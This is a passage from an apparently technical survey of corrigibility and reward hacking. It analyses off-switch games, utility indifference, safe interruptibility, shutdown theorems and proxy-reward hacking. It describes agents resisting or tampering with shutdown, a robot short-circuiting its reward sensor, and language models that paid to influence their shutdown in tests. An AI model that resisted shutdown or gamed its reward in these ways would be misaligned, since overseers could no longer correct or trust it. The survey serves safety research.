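| Overman and Bayati | Nothing | Yes |
| Tong | The human's preferences, from the AI; the quality of the proposal, from the human | No, although beliefs change between rounds |

Nayebi also builds on the off-switch game, in work that the next section covers.

### Is it a failure to act without asking?

The file-deletion assistant does nothing wrong by the game's measure. A user who could choose between the two assistants in advance would prefer the one that runs legacy code without asking, since it earns 7/4 instead of 1.

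Garber and colleagues still see reason for concern, because the payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about. They cite results by Abel and colleagues and by Skalse and Abate on goals that rewards can't express. An AI that avoids shutdown to maximise an incomplete payoff may be acting against the human's full preferences.

Carey's example makes this concern more serious. An off-switch is most valuable when the AI's goal is wrong, and an AI with a wrong goal can be just as confident as one with the right goal. The file-deletion assistant gains an average of 3/4 per request by not always waiting. This gain would disappear if each request also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 750 that the user would have prevented if asked. For an AI whose goals nobody can verify, acting without asking is therefore a safety failure, even if it is optimal under the payoff the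 designers wrote down.

How serious the failure is depends on what the AI does to avoid waiting. In the game, running a script without permission and disabling the off-switch are the same action, although an assistant could run the script and leave the switch working. The AI also moves before the human has given any order. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would distinguish between preventing a requested shutdown and preventing one that nobody has requested. This preference depends on the history, because the two cases can continue identically and differ only in whether the agent disobeyed a request.

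Designers could require the assistant to wait every time, but this would lower the expected payoff in the file-deletion game by 3/4 per request. A better option is for the assistant to tell the user which version the code is for. It can then wait every time, and the expected payoff rises to (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2.

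## Corrigibility over many steps

An AI agent that works for weeks can affect its own shutdown long before anyone reaches for the switch. For example, it can hand its work to a program that has no switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set five criteria for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
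3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

Soares and colleagues found no utility function that meets all five.

### Making an agent indifferent to the button

In the model, the agent takes an action, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a second action. Utility may depend on all three steps, so the objective covers the whole history.

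A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If it is lower than what the agent expects from carrying on, the agent will pay to keep the button unpressed. If it is higher, the agent will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent to the button instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, the agent gets its task utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it gets U_S + f(a₁), where U_S rewards shutting down and

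f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed, a₁] − E[U_S | pressed, a₁]

This correction gives the agent the same expected value whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. Suppose the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, which makes the correction 10. If blocking the button lowered the task's value to 9, the correction would also fall to 9, so the agent would leave the button alone.

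The proof uses only expected values, so it also holds for hidden states and history-dependent objectives, but the correction is harder to compute in those cases. In a finite MDP with a state-based reward, one correction for each state-action pair is enough, because the past doesn't affect expected future rewards. Soares and colleagues note that, in general, a longer run needs a correction for every partial history.

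Utility indifference fails the fourth criterion. If the agent writes software for heavy machinery, it won't give up any utility to make the machinery obey the button, because the correction compensates it for whatever goes wrong after a press. Utility indifference also fails the third criterion. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. Both failures occur even if the agent sees everything.

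*Human Control* describes a variant called causal indifference, which evaluates each plan as if someone outside the system had set the button. The arm then has no effect on the coin, so the arm is worth only 5. The agent also has a reason to prepare for a shutdown, but it still has no reason to keep people properly informed. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) constructs a safety layer that gives agents an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proofs cover "non-hostile universes", which have no forces strong enough to break the layer.

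### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* examines whether repeated interruptions teach an agent to avoid them. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a job outside to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers want it to go out.

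Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than an event in its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own choices become optimal for a world without further interruptions.

Q-learning has this property in an MDP. When an action leads from s to s′, Q-learning moves its estimate of that action's value towards the reward plus γ times the value of the best action in s′, even if someone then forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes in s′, so interruptions affect its estimates.

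A two-state example shows the difference. With γ = 0.5, the agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in the first state, or earn 1 by moving to the second state and another 1 by moving back. Without interruptions, moving back and forth is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time in the second state, and it earns 0 when they do, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa update on the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

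The proofs explicitly assume that the MDP is finite, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If people always interrupted the agent in some state and it always obeyed, it could never try the other actions there, so the agent must sometimes ignore interruptions. For example, on the nth visit to a state, it can explore with probability c/√n and ignore an interruption with probability c′/√n. With c′ = 1, the agent still has a 1% chance of ignoring an interruption on its ten-thousandth visit.

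The result for Q-learning fails if the agent learns from observations that don't reveal the state. Suppose a delivery robot passes through empty and crowded corridors equally often but can't tell them apart. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 in an empty corridor and 0 in a crowded one, while driving slowly always earns 0.6. The robot should drive slowly, because driving fast earns only 0.5 on average. But suppose people make it slow down in crowded corridors. As it comes to obey almost every time, nearly all its experience of driving fast comes from empty corridors, so it learns that driving fast earns about 1. It then drives fast in crowded corridors whenever nobody stops it.

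Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for general history-based environments, but only for an ideal agent that no computer could run. The agent goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t, it starts a run of log t random actions with probability about 1/(2√t). It ignores an interruption with probability 1/log(t + 1), which is still about 7% after a million steps.

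Over time, the average gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero. The proof allows hidden states but doesn't cover random environments. The comparison also starts from the agent's own history, so an agent that has broken itself while exploring counts as optimal if nothing better is still possible.

### An impossibility result for a single reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts with a finite POMDP that has three special features:

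- An action OFF leads to a state with a reward of 0 forever.
- An action REWIRE replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but have positive rewards.

An agent that maximises its discounted reward avoids OFF whenever carrying on is worth more than 0, and takes REWIRE whenever it can. It also goes through a catastrophic state to reach a large enough reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can meet all five criteria in every POMDP of this kind.

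The proof compares the rewards that follow OFF and REWIRE, so it doesn't matter what the agent sees or whether transitions are Markov. Nayebi is therefore right to extend the result to environments that depend on the whole history. But the objective there is still a sum of rewards with the same tempting values.

The result doesn't extend to history-dependent objectives. An objective that gives the lowest possible value to every history containing REWIRE removes the incentive to rewire. More generally, every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function over histories, including a corrigible one if it exists.

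The theorem also has little bearing on rewards that designers choose for safety, since its premises fix the reward for being off at 0 and make tampering rewarding. Nayebi's own solution combines five utilities into one number per round and maximises the discounted sum. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the solution rewards the agent for waiting and the game it applies to has no REWIRE action.

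### Five ranked utilities

The solution applies first to the one-round game of Garber and colleagues, with the addition that the assistant can send the human a message.

| Utility | Value |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| U₂, switch access | Minus the change in the expected chance that the off-switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
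| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary values, given the assistant's beliefs |
| U₅, task | Between −B and B |

U₄ adapts attainable utility preservation to beliefs. The assistant maximises the sum of αᵢUᵢ, where the weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ ÷ |c|

Here c is the nonzero value of U₄ closest to 0. For example, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions when B = 1 and c = −0.5.

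According to Theorem 1, every optimal assistant waits, preserves access to the switch, tells the truth, incurs no impact penalty and otherwise does its task as well as possible. To prove that it waits, Nayebi replaces each decision to act alone with a decision to wait. With the weights above, this gains 20 from U₁ and loses at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 from the other utilities, so waiting is always better. A similar comparison shows that the assistant doesn't lie.

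These two arguments use only the highest and lowest values of each utility. They therefore hold with hidden states and for any bounded task utility over histories, however well the human chooses. They avoid the problem in the file-deletion game because the designers reward the assistant directly for waiting. The rules of the game also guarantee that a refusal stops the assistant.

The definition of the switch-access utility is flawed. Nayebi calls the switch functional if waiting and then receiving a refusal leads to a shutdown state. But the definition of shutdown states includes every state that follows a refusal, so the switch counts as functional even if the assistant has cut the switch's wires, and U₂ is always 0. Defining shutdown states independently would fix this. The human's answer could then reveal whether the switch works, so waiting might incur a penalty under U₂, and α₁ would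 have to exceed 13 instead of 9.5 in the example.

### When the human's answer counts as an impact

The proof that U₄ is 0 has a more serious problem. U₄ compares the assistant's beliefs before it acts with its beliefs after it sees the human's answer, and that answer is evidence about the hidden state in a game where the human has private information.

In the file-deletion game, suppose the assistant has legacy code and thinks the computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0. Let the only auxiliary value be 1 if the computer can run a program that needs version 2.0, and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.5. The assistant truthfully says that its code is for version 1.0, so the user approves if the computer runs version 1.0 and refuses if it runs 2.0. The user's answer reveals the version, and the expected value becomes 0 or 1. U₄ is then −0.5 either way, even though the computer's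 version hasn't changed.

If the assistant says nothing, the user refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which is just as revealing. If these are the only options, every policy that waits incurs the penalty, so the theorem's claim that U₄ is 0 is false. The proof assumes that some truthful message has no impact, but none exists here.

The penalty can also make the assistant less helpful. Suppose the assistant can send a vague but true warning, "this code may fail", that makes the user refuse on both versions. The user's answer then doesn't depend on their private information, so it reveals nothing and U₄ is 0. Because U₄ outranks the task, the assistant prefers this warning to the message that would let the user decide correctly.

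If everyone saw the state, the answer would carry no new information about it, and the penalty would reflect only real changes. With hidden states, designers could compute the assistant's new beliefs before the human answers. Evidence alone doesn't change the expected auxiliary values when they are averaged over the possible answers, so asking would incur no penalty. But approved actions can still change the world, so U₄ need not be 0. A weaker version of the claim would then hold, in which the assistant, with suitable weights, chooses the truthful message with the smallest expected penalty.

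### The bound for many rounds

Theorem 3 covers T rounds with discount factor γ. The hidden state changes by Markov transitions, and both players may use the whole history. The theorem allows for errors in the learned utilities and in the assistant's planning. It bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or incurs an impact penalty by

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

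where ε combines the two kinds of error and C depends on the weights.

The proof changes one decision at a time and assumes that the change could make every later round as bad as possible. It therefore doesn't use Markov transitions, but the gain in the current round must then exceed the largest possible total loss over all later rounds. For the impact penalty, the gain is at most α₄. The largest loss is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights (with α₅ multiplied by B), and that sum is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are larger than α₄. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which means γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3, which overlooks the effect of the other weights. Including the condition for waiting lowers the limit to 1/11.

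An agent with γ = 1/11 values all later rounds together at most a tenth as much as the current one, so it already has little reason to resist shutdown for the sake of future rewards. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is larger, but clipping the task reward doesn't help, because the limit on γ applies even if that reward is always 0.

For a small γ, the bound grows quickly. With γ = 0.05 and five rounds, the sum in brackets is 168,421, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny. The file-deletion example also contradicts the theorem. With no errors, the bound is 0, but the assistant is certain to incur an impact penalty in the first round.

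Two further guarantees are weak. Nayebi models gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. After 100 rounds without a failure, the theorem shows only that the meter has at most a 99.6% chance of ever having passed 0.9. The second guarantee, that the human benefits, requires a worst-case expected task utility of at least B. B is also the maximum, so every round must earn the maximum, and the formula then allows no error.

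To satisfy the fourth criterion, Nayebi assumes that every agent the assistant creates inherits the five utilities. No algorithm can always decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that a hacker has modified, will ever break the rules. Nayebi proposes a test that covers a limited number of steps, but it passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below a quarter.

### Corrigibility without states

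*Human Control* does not use MDPs. Its models are networks of variables, with arrows that show which variables influence which others. The AI's first decision influences whether the human asks it to shut down. That request influences the AI's second decision, which determines whether it shuts down and so affects the human's utility.

The main result is that the human does at least as well as a neutral level of 0, on average, under three conditions:

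- Obedience: the AI shuts down whenever the human asks.
- Vigilance: the human asks whenever they would expect shutdown to be better than carrying on, given what they can see and how the AI actually behaves.
- Caution: shutting the AI down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

The proof has two cases, depending on what the human sees. If what the human sees makes carrying on look worse than shutdown, the human asks the AI to shut down and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutdown on average. The human therefore does at least as well as if the AI had always shut down, which is worth at least 0 by the third condition.

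This argument needs no Markov transitions or rewards for single steps, and it holds even if the human has only a partial view. Suppose 20% of clean installation logs hide a failure worth −10 and the rest reflect a success worth 5. An installation with a clean log is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, so a vigilant human can let the AI continue. The theorem protects the human on average but doesn't prevent the hidden failures. It also requires the human to judge correctly how often clean logs are misleading, which is difficult if the AI has learned to produce misleading logs.

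For problems with many steps, *Human Control* suggests treating each moment as a separate problem, in which all earlier decisions count as the AI's first decision. The conditions must then hold at every moment. They also show a gap in utility indifference, since an indifferent agent may already have made itself impossible to shut down by the time the human asks.

### Thornley's shutdown theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks when an agent will try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out Thornley's first theorem, in which an agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. The agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and tries to cause a press if it prefers what happens afterward.

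For example, suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone and a 10% chance if the agent interferes. Interfering makes the agent's preferred outcome 40 percentage points more likely. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and that it plans by predicting its own later choices.

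The setting is a modified MDP, but the agent has preferences over whole histories and over lotteries between them. These lotteries reflect the agent's own uncertainty, so hidden states make no difference. The most important assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards. Without this assumption, the theorem fails, because an agent with a strong enough aversion to tampering leaves the button alone. Thornley argues that such an aversion would be hard to train.

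| Result | Restated version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An indifferent agent won't pay to change the chance of a press | Hidden states, objective over histories | Carries over |
| Q-learning is safely interruptible | Hidden states, learning from the latest observation | False without the assumption |
| | Histories as states, no restarts | True but uninformative |
| Nayebi's impossibility result | Environment that depends on the whole history | Carries over |
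| | Objective over histories | False without the assumption |
| Nayebi's assistant waits and tells the truth | Hidden states, task utility over histories | Carries over |
| Nayebi's assistant incurs no impact penalty | Hidden states, human with private information | False without the assumption |
| Obedience, vigilance and caution ensure benefit | Partial view for the human | Carries over |
| Thornley's theorem | Hidden states | Carries over |
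| | Agent may care about having tampered | False without the assumption |

### No preference between a short run and a long one

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Such an agent prefers two coins to one when the trajectories are the same length, but it has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one.

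Neither a state-based reward nor a utility function over histories can produce these preferences. A utility function would have to give a long run with two coins the same value as a short run with one coin and the same value as a short run with two. The two short runs would then be equally good, but the agent prefers the one with two coins. POST therefore requires giving up completeness, the first of the expected-utility axioms.

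Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Such an agent has no reason to use resources to delay or hasten its shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this can make agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short run and 99 in a long one. If it chooses each length half the time, it collects at most 50 coins on average, whereas an ordinary agent would collect 99. The gap can be as large as we like. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

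*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tests a training method for POST called DReST. Over a series of runs, DReST reduces the reward each time the agent repeats a length it has already chosen. An agent that remembered its earlier runs could alternate between lengths, so the method relies on hiding this part of the history. The agent then has to choose at random, as in the example with two look-alike states.

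*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to deep reinforcement learning and language models. It measures usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collects, given the length of the run, so it doesn't count the coins an agent loses by choosing a short run. Agents trained with DReST scored 11% or 18% higher than agents with a more conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm.

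The language models also faced an unfamiliar test in which they could pay to influence when shutdown would happen. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

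The training clearly carried over to the new setting, but the average probabilities are far from the 0 that Thornley's theory predicts for an agent that ignores how likely each length is. How much this matters depends on how the system picks its actions. If it always takes the model's most likely choice, it will rarely interfere. If it samples from the model's probabilities, and each choice independently has a 30% chance of interference, it has a 97% chance of interfering at least once in ten choices.

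## When a proxy reward can be hacked

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they train agents on a proxy reward and hope that raising it also raises the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this can go wrong. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the values of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

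J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. A pair is always unhackable if the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies the same way, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The question is whether any other pairs are unhackable.

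In the paper's example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns the sum of their rewards.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms, 1 to 0, but the true reward is 1 against 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen, 2 to 1, but the true reward is 2.5 against 3 |

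The two safe pairs stop being safe if the robot can choose at random. In the first row, cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic one time in a hundred, and otherwise does nothing, earns 0.01 on both on average. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.99.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a finite MDP, a proxy reward can be hacked on the set of all stationary policies unless it is equivalent to the true reward or one of the two is trivial. The same holds if we consider only policies close to the best one, or only nearly deterministic policies.

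### Where the proof uses visit counts

A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each reward function therefore divides the space of visit counts into parallel planes, and all points on a plane have the same value. Policies that take every action with some positive probability fill a solid region of this space. If the two reward functions' planes through a point inside this region have different tilts, some nearby policy has a higher value under one reward function and a lower value under the other, which makes the pair hackable. The planes of an unhackable pair must therefore coincide, so the two reward functions rank policies the same way.

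When policies are plotted by their discounted state-action visit counts, those with equal expected return lie on flat sheets only if the reward is state-based. For the policies to fill a solid region, there must be finitely many states, all reachable, and the agent must be able to adjust its action probabilities separately in each state, which it can't do if some states look the same. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only finite MDPs and state-based rewards.

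### Agents with memory

The paper gives an easier proof for agents with memory. If a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither reward is trivial, some policy is best under both. Consider one policy that is best under the first reward and another that is best under the second. If the second policy earns strictly more of the second reward than the first policy does, it must earn at least as much of the first reward, or the pair would be hackable, so it is best under both. If the two policies earn the same amount of the second reward, the first policy is best under both. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both.

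Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture under each reward rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum. Any other policy π therefore has the same value as the mixture with λ = α under the first reward and λ = β under the second. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, α must equal β for every policy, which makes the rewards equivalent.

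For the cleaning robot with the proxy 1, 1, 0, the best policy cleans everything and the worst cleans nothing. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 out of 3 and a proxy reward of 0 out of 2, so α is 1/3 and β is 0. A robot that cleans everything one time in six earns a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.33. This policy earns less true reward than cleaning only the kitchen, but more proxy reward.

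A stationary policy can't pick one of two policies at random at the start and then stick to it. In a corridor, for example, picking "always left" or "always right" once is different from picking a direction at random at every step.

The proof requires only that the value of flipping a coin to choose between two policies is a weighted average of the two policies' values. This is true of the expected value of any objective over histories, whether or not the agent sees the state. The agent must remember how the coin landed, but it can infer this from its action-observation history. The theorem therefore also covers history-dependent objectives and hidden states. So scoring a language agent's whole transcripts instead of single steps doesn't make a proxy safe. Unless the grader ranks policies exactly as the developers would, some change in behaviour will raise the agent's score and make the developers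 worse off.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts a proxy as hackable when a change lowers the proxy reward but raises the true reward. For example, a dishwashing proxy is hackable if an agent could leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change instead, but training an agent to wash dishes is very unlikely to produce that behavior.

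### Memoryless agents and look-alike states

Singh and colleagues give an example with two states that look alike to the agent, where action A leads to X and action B leads to Y. In this example, a memoryless agent's policies form only a curve in the space of visit counts. A curve has no interior, so the argument about sheets fails.

The theorem still holds for discounted rewards if the agent can randomise, but it needs a different proof. Suppose policies π and π′ have equal value under the first reward, and π′ has higher value under the second.

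1. If a tiny change to π raised the first reward, the changed policy would beat π′ on the first reward and still lose to it on the second, so the pair would be hackable. Tiny changes to π can therefore only lower the first reward. By the same reasoning, tiny changes to π′ can only raise it.
2. Some policies therefore lie below the tied value and others above it. Moving gradually from a lower one to a higher one, we pass a policy z at which the first reward crosses the tied value.
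3. On the second reward, z must be at least as good as π′. Otherwise a policy just above the crossing would beat π′ on the first reward and lose on the second. It must also be no better than π, or a policy just below the crossing would lose to π on the first reward and beat it on the second. But π is worse than π′, so this is impossible.

Two policies with equal value under one reward must therefore have equal value under the other, which makes the rewards equivalent. The proof requires value to be an analytic function of the action probabilities, meaning that it is smooth and can't be constant over one stretch and vary over the next. Discounted rewards in a finite POMDP meet this condition, and so does any objective over histories of fixed length. Long-run averages need a separate check because they can jump when the probability of an action reaches 0.

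However, two rewards can be equivalent for memoryless agents and still rank policies with memory differently. In the two-state example, suppose the proxy gives 1 for each A and the true reward gives 1 for each step that stays in X. A memoryless agent that picks A with probability q has a long-run average of q on the proxy and q² on the true reward. Both averages increase with q, so the pair is unhackable for memoryless agents. At q = 0.4, the averages are 0.4 and 0.16. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B, which averages 0.5 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. Switching from the q = 0.4 policy to alternating raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so giving an agent memory can make an unhackable proxy hackable.

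### Why finite sets of policies allow exceptions

Skalse and colleagues prove the opposite result for finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic stationary policies of a finite MDP. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their theorem. It shows that for any reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts don't all lie on one line, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to that reward. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, which isn't enough because a non-trivial proxy must rank two such policies either as the true reward does or in reverse.

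We can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. Every ranking of two policies eventually reverses, but the two must tie first. If there are finitely many policies, we can stop at the first tie. The resulting proxy gives equal value to some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it reverses no rankings, like the proxy that leaves out the kitchen.

If we treat histories as states and runs have a fixed length, the set of deterministic policies is still finite, so exceptions still exist. But the set grows very quickly with the length of the run. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 128 policies that behave differently over three steps and 2¹⁰²³ over ten.

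The exceptions also become less useful, because a deterministic agent can treat random observations as coin tosses. Suppose the cleaning robot sees a coin land before it starts. The rule "clean the attic on heads, otherwise do nothing" earns 0.5 on both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is hackable again, because switching from cleaning the kitchen to the coin rule raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

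More generally, suppose each reward is rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, and the agent first sees n fair coin tosses that affect nothing else. If the pair is unhackable, any policy's values under the two rewards can differ by at most 1/2ⁿ, by the argument about mixing the best and worst policies. With ten tosses, that is less than 0.001. Agents built on language models see a lot of incidental randomness, such as the last digits of timestamps, so limiting them to deterministic policies gives little protection against hacking.

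### When the reward signal is corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies whether a clever agent could recognize a faulty reward. It uses a corrupt-reward MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with an added corruption function that turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

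The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards concerns regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew everything from the start. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible worst-case regret.

The proof pairs each world with its opposite. Suppose the robot spends each of 100 steps in either the shower, where its sensor reads 1, or the kitchen, where it reads 0. The readings are correct in one world, but in the other the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends k steps in the shower, it falls short of the maximum reward by 100 − k in the first world and k in the second, and one of these is at least 50.

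Everitt and colleagues define agents as policies on the whole observed history, so the theorem already covers agents with memory. It also holds for hidden states and history-dependent objectives, because we can reverse those objectives in the same way. The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because it allows the observed reward to be unrelated to the true one.

The solution is to let the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. Suppose at most q states corrupt the reports the agent receives there. If the agent can get reports about each state from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, it can learn the true reward in finite time. In the second case, it takes a majority vote, since at most q of the reports are wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning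 can't meet this condition if there is any corruption, because each state reports only on itself. Everitt and colleagues think that learning from stories, or from careful human evaluations given in a safe place, could meet it. The condition assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who is misinformed about what happened.

The majority vote also requires the agent to know where each report came from. Suppose at each step an agent lands at random in one of three look-alike rooms: room 1 half the time, and rooms 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. In each room it receives a report on whether the reward of room 1 is 0 or 1, and the report is wrong only in room 1. If the agent could tell the rooms apart, it would trust the two whose reports agree. Because it can't, it receives each answer half the time, in random order, whatever the truth is. The example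 meets the theorem's other conditions, so the theorem is false without full observability.

If histories are the states, the agent can never return to an earlier state, so the theorem's premise that it can reach every state from every other fails. One faulty place also corrupts many histories. If a robot moves freely among ten rooms for three steps and only the shower is faulty, 100 of its 1,000 possible routes end there, so q rises from 1 to 100.

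For agents without independent reward data, Everitt and colleagues suggest a quantilizer that picks at random among states with high observed reward. Its average regret per step is at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state. A maximiser can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions. But the quantilizer's guarantee depends on the share of corrupt states being small. If each state is a history, and one visit to a corrupt place is enough to falsify the rest of the log, then about 63% of random 1,000-step histories are corrupt.

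### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. For example, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left the other cars waiting.

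One definition of reward hacking applies to r-correlated proxies, whose correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

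Their theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) ÷ r

Each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts d are from the base policy's counts d₀, with both scaled to add up to 1:

χ² = Σ d(s, a)² ÷ d₀(s, a) − 1

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much the remainder's average can rise when the visit counts change. The new policy must visit only state-action pairs that the base policy sometimes visits, because otherwise χ² is infinite.

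The bound can become useless if we treat whole histories as states. Suppose each step brings a fresh, random request. Whatever the request, the base policy gives a long answer 50% of the time and the new policy gives one 60% of the time. The proxy reward is 1 for each long answer, and r is 0.8. The table shows what the theorem guarantees for these two policies when we score single steps and when we score complete runs.

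| What we score | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Runs of 20 steps | 0.89 | 1.19 | 0.30 |
| Runs of 50 steps | 1.41 | 6.11 | −0.09 |
| Runs of 100 steps | 2.00 | 49.5 | −2.78 |

The proxy gain grows with the square root of the number of steps, while χ² grows exponentially. So for long runs, the theorem no longer rules out a loss, even though the policy has changed only slightly at each step.

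When states are hidden, the bound still holds for the visit counts of the real states, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent picks its actions. But designers may only be able to measure how often the agent takes each action after each observation, and the bound fails for those counts. In the example with states X and Y, suppose the proxy reward is 1 for each A, and the true reward is the same plus 1 for staying in the same state and minus 1 for switching. A base policy that picks A or B with equal probability averages 0.5 per step on both rewards, which are positively correlated. A policy that alternates between A and B takes each action as often as the base policy does, so χ² is 0 and the proxy reward doesn't change, but the true reward falls to −0.5 per step.

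Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on χ² in five environments. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy alone lowered this to −599.0. Adding a χ² penalty on changes in action probabilities gave −74.8, while a χ² penalty on changes in visit counts gave −47.6. The penalty on action probabilities did worse because small changes in dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels.

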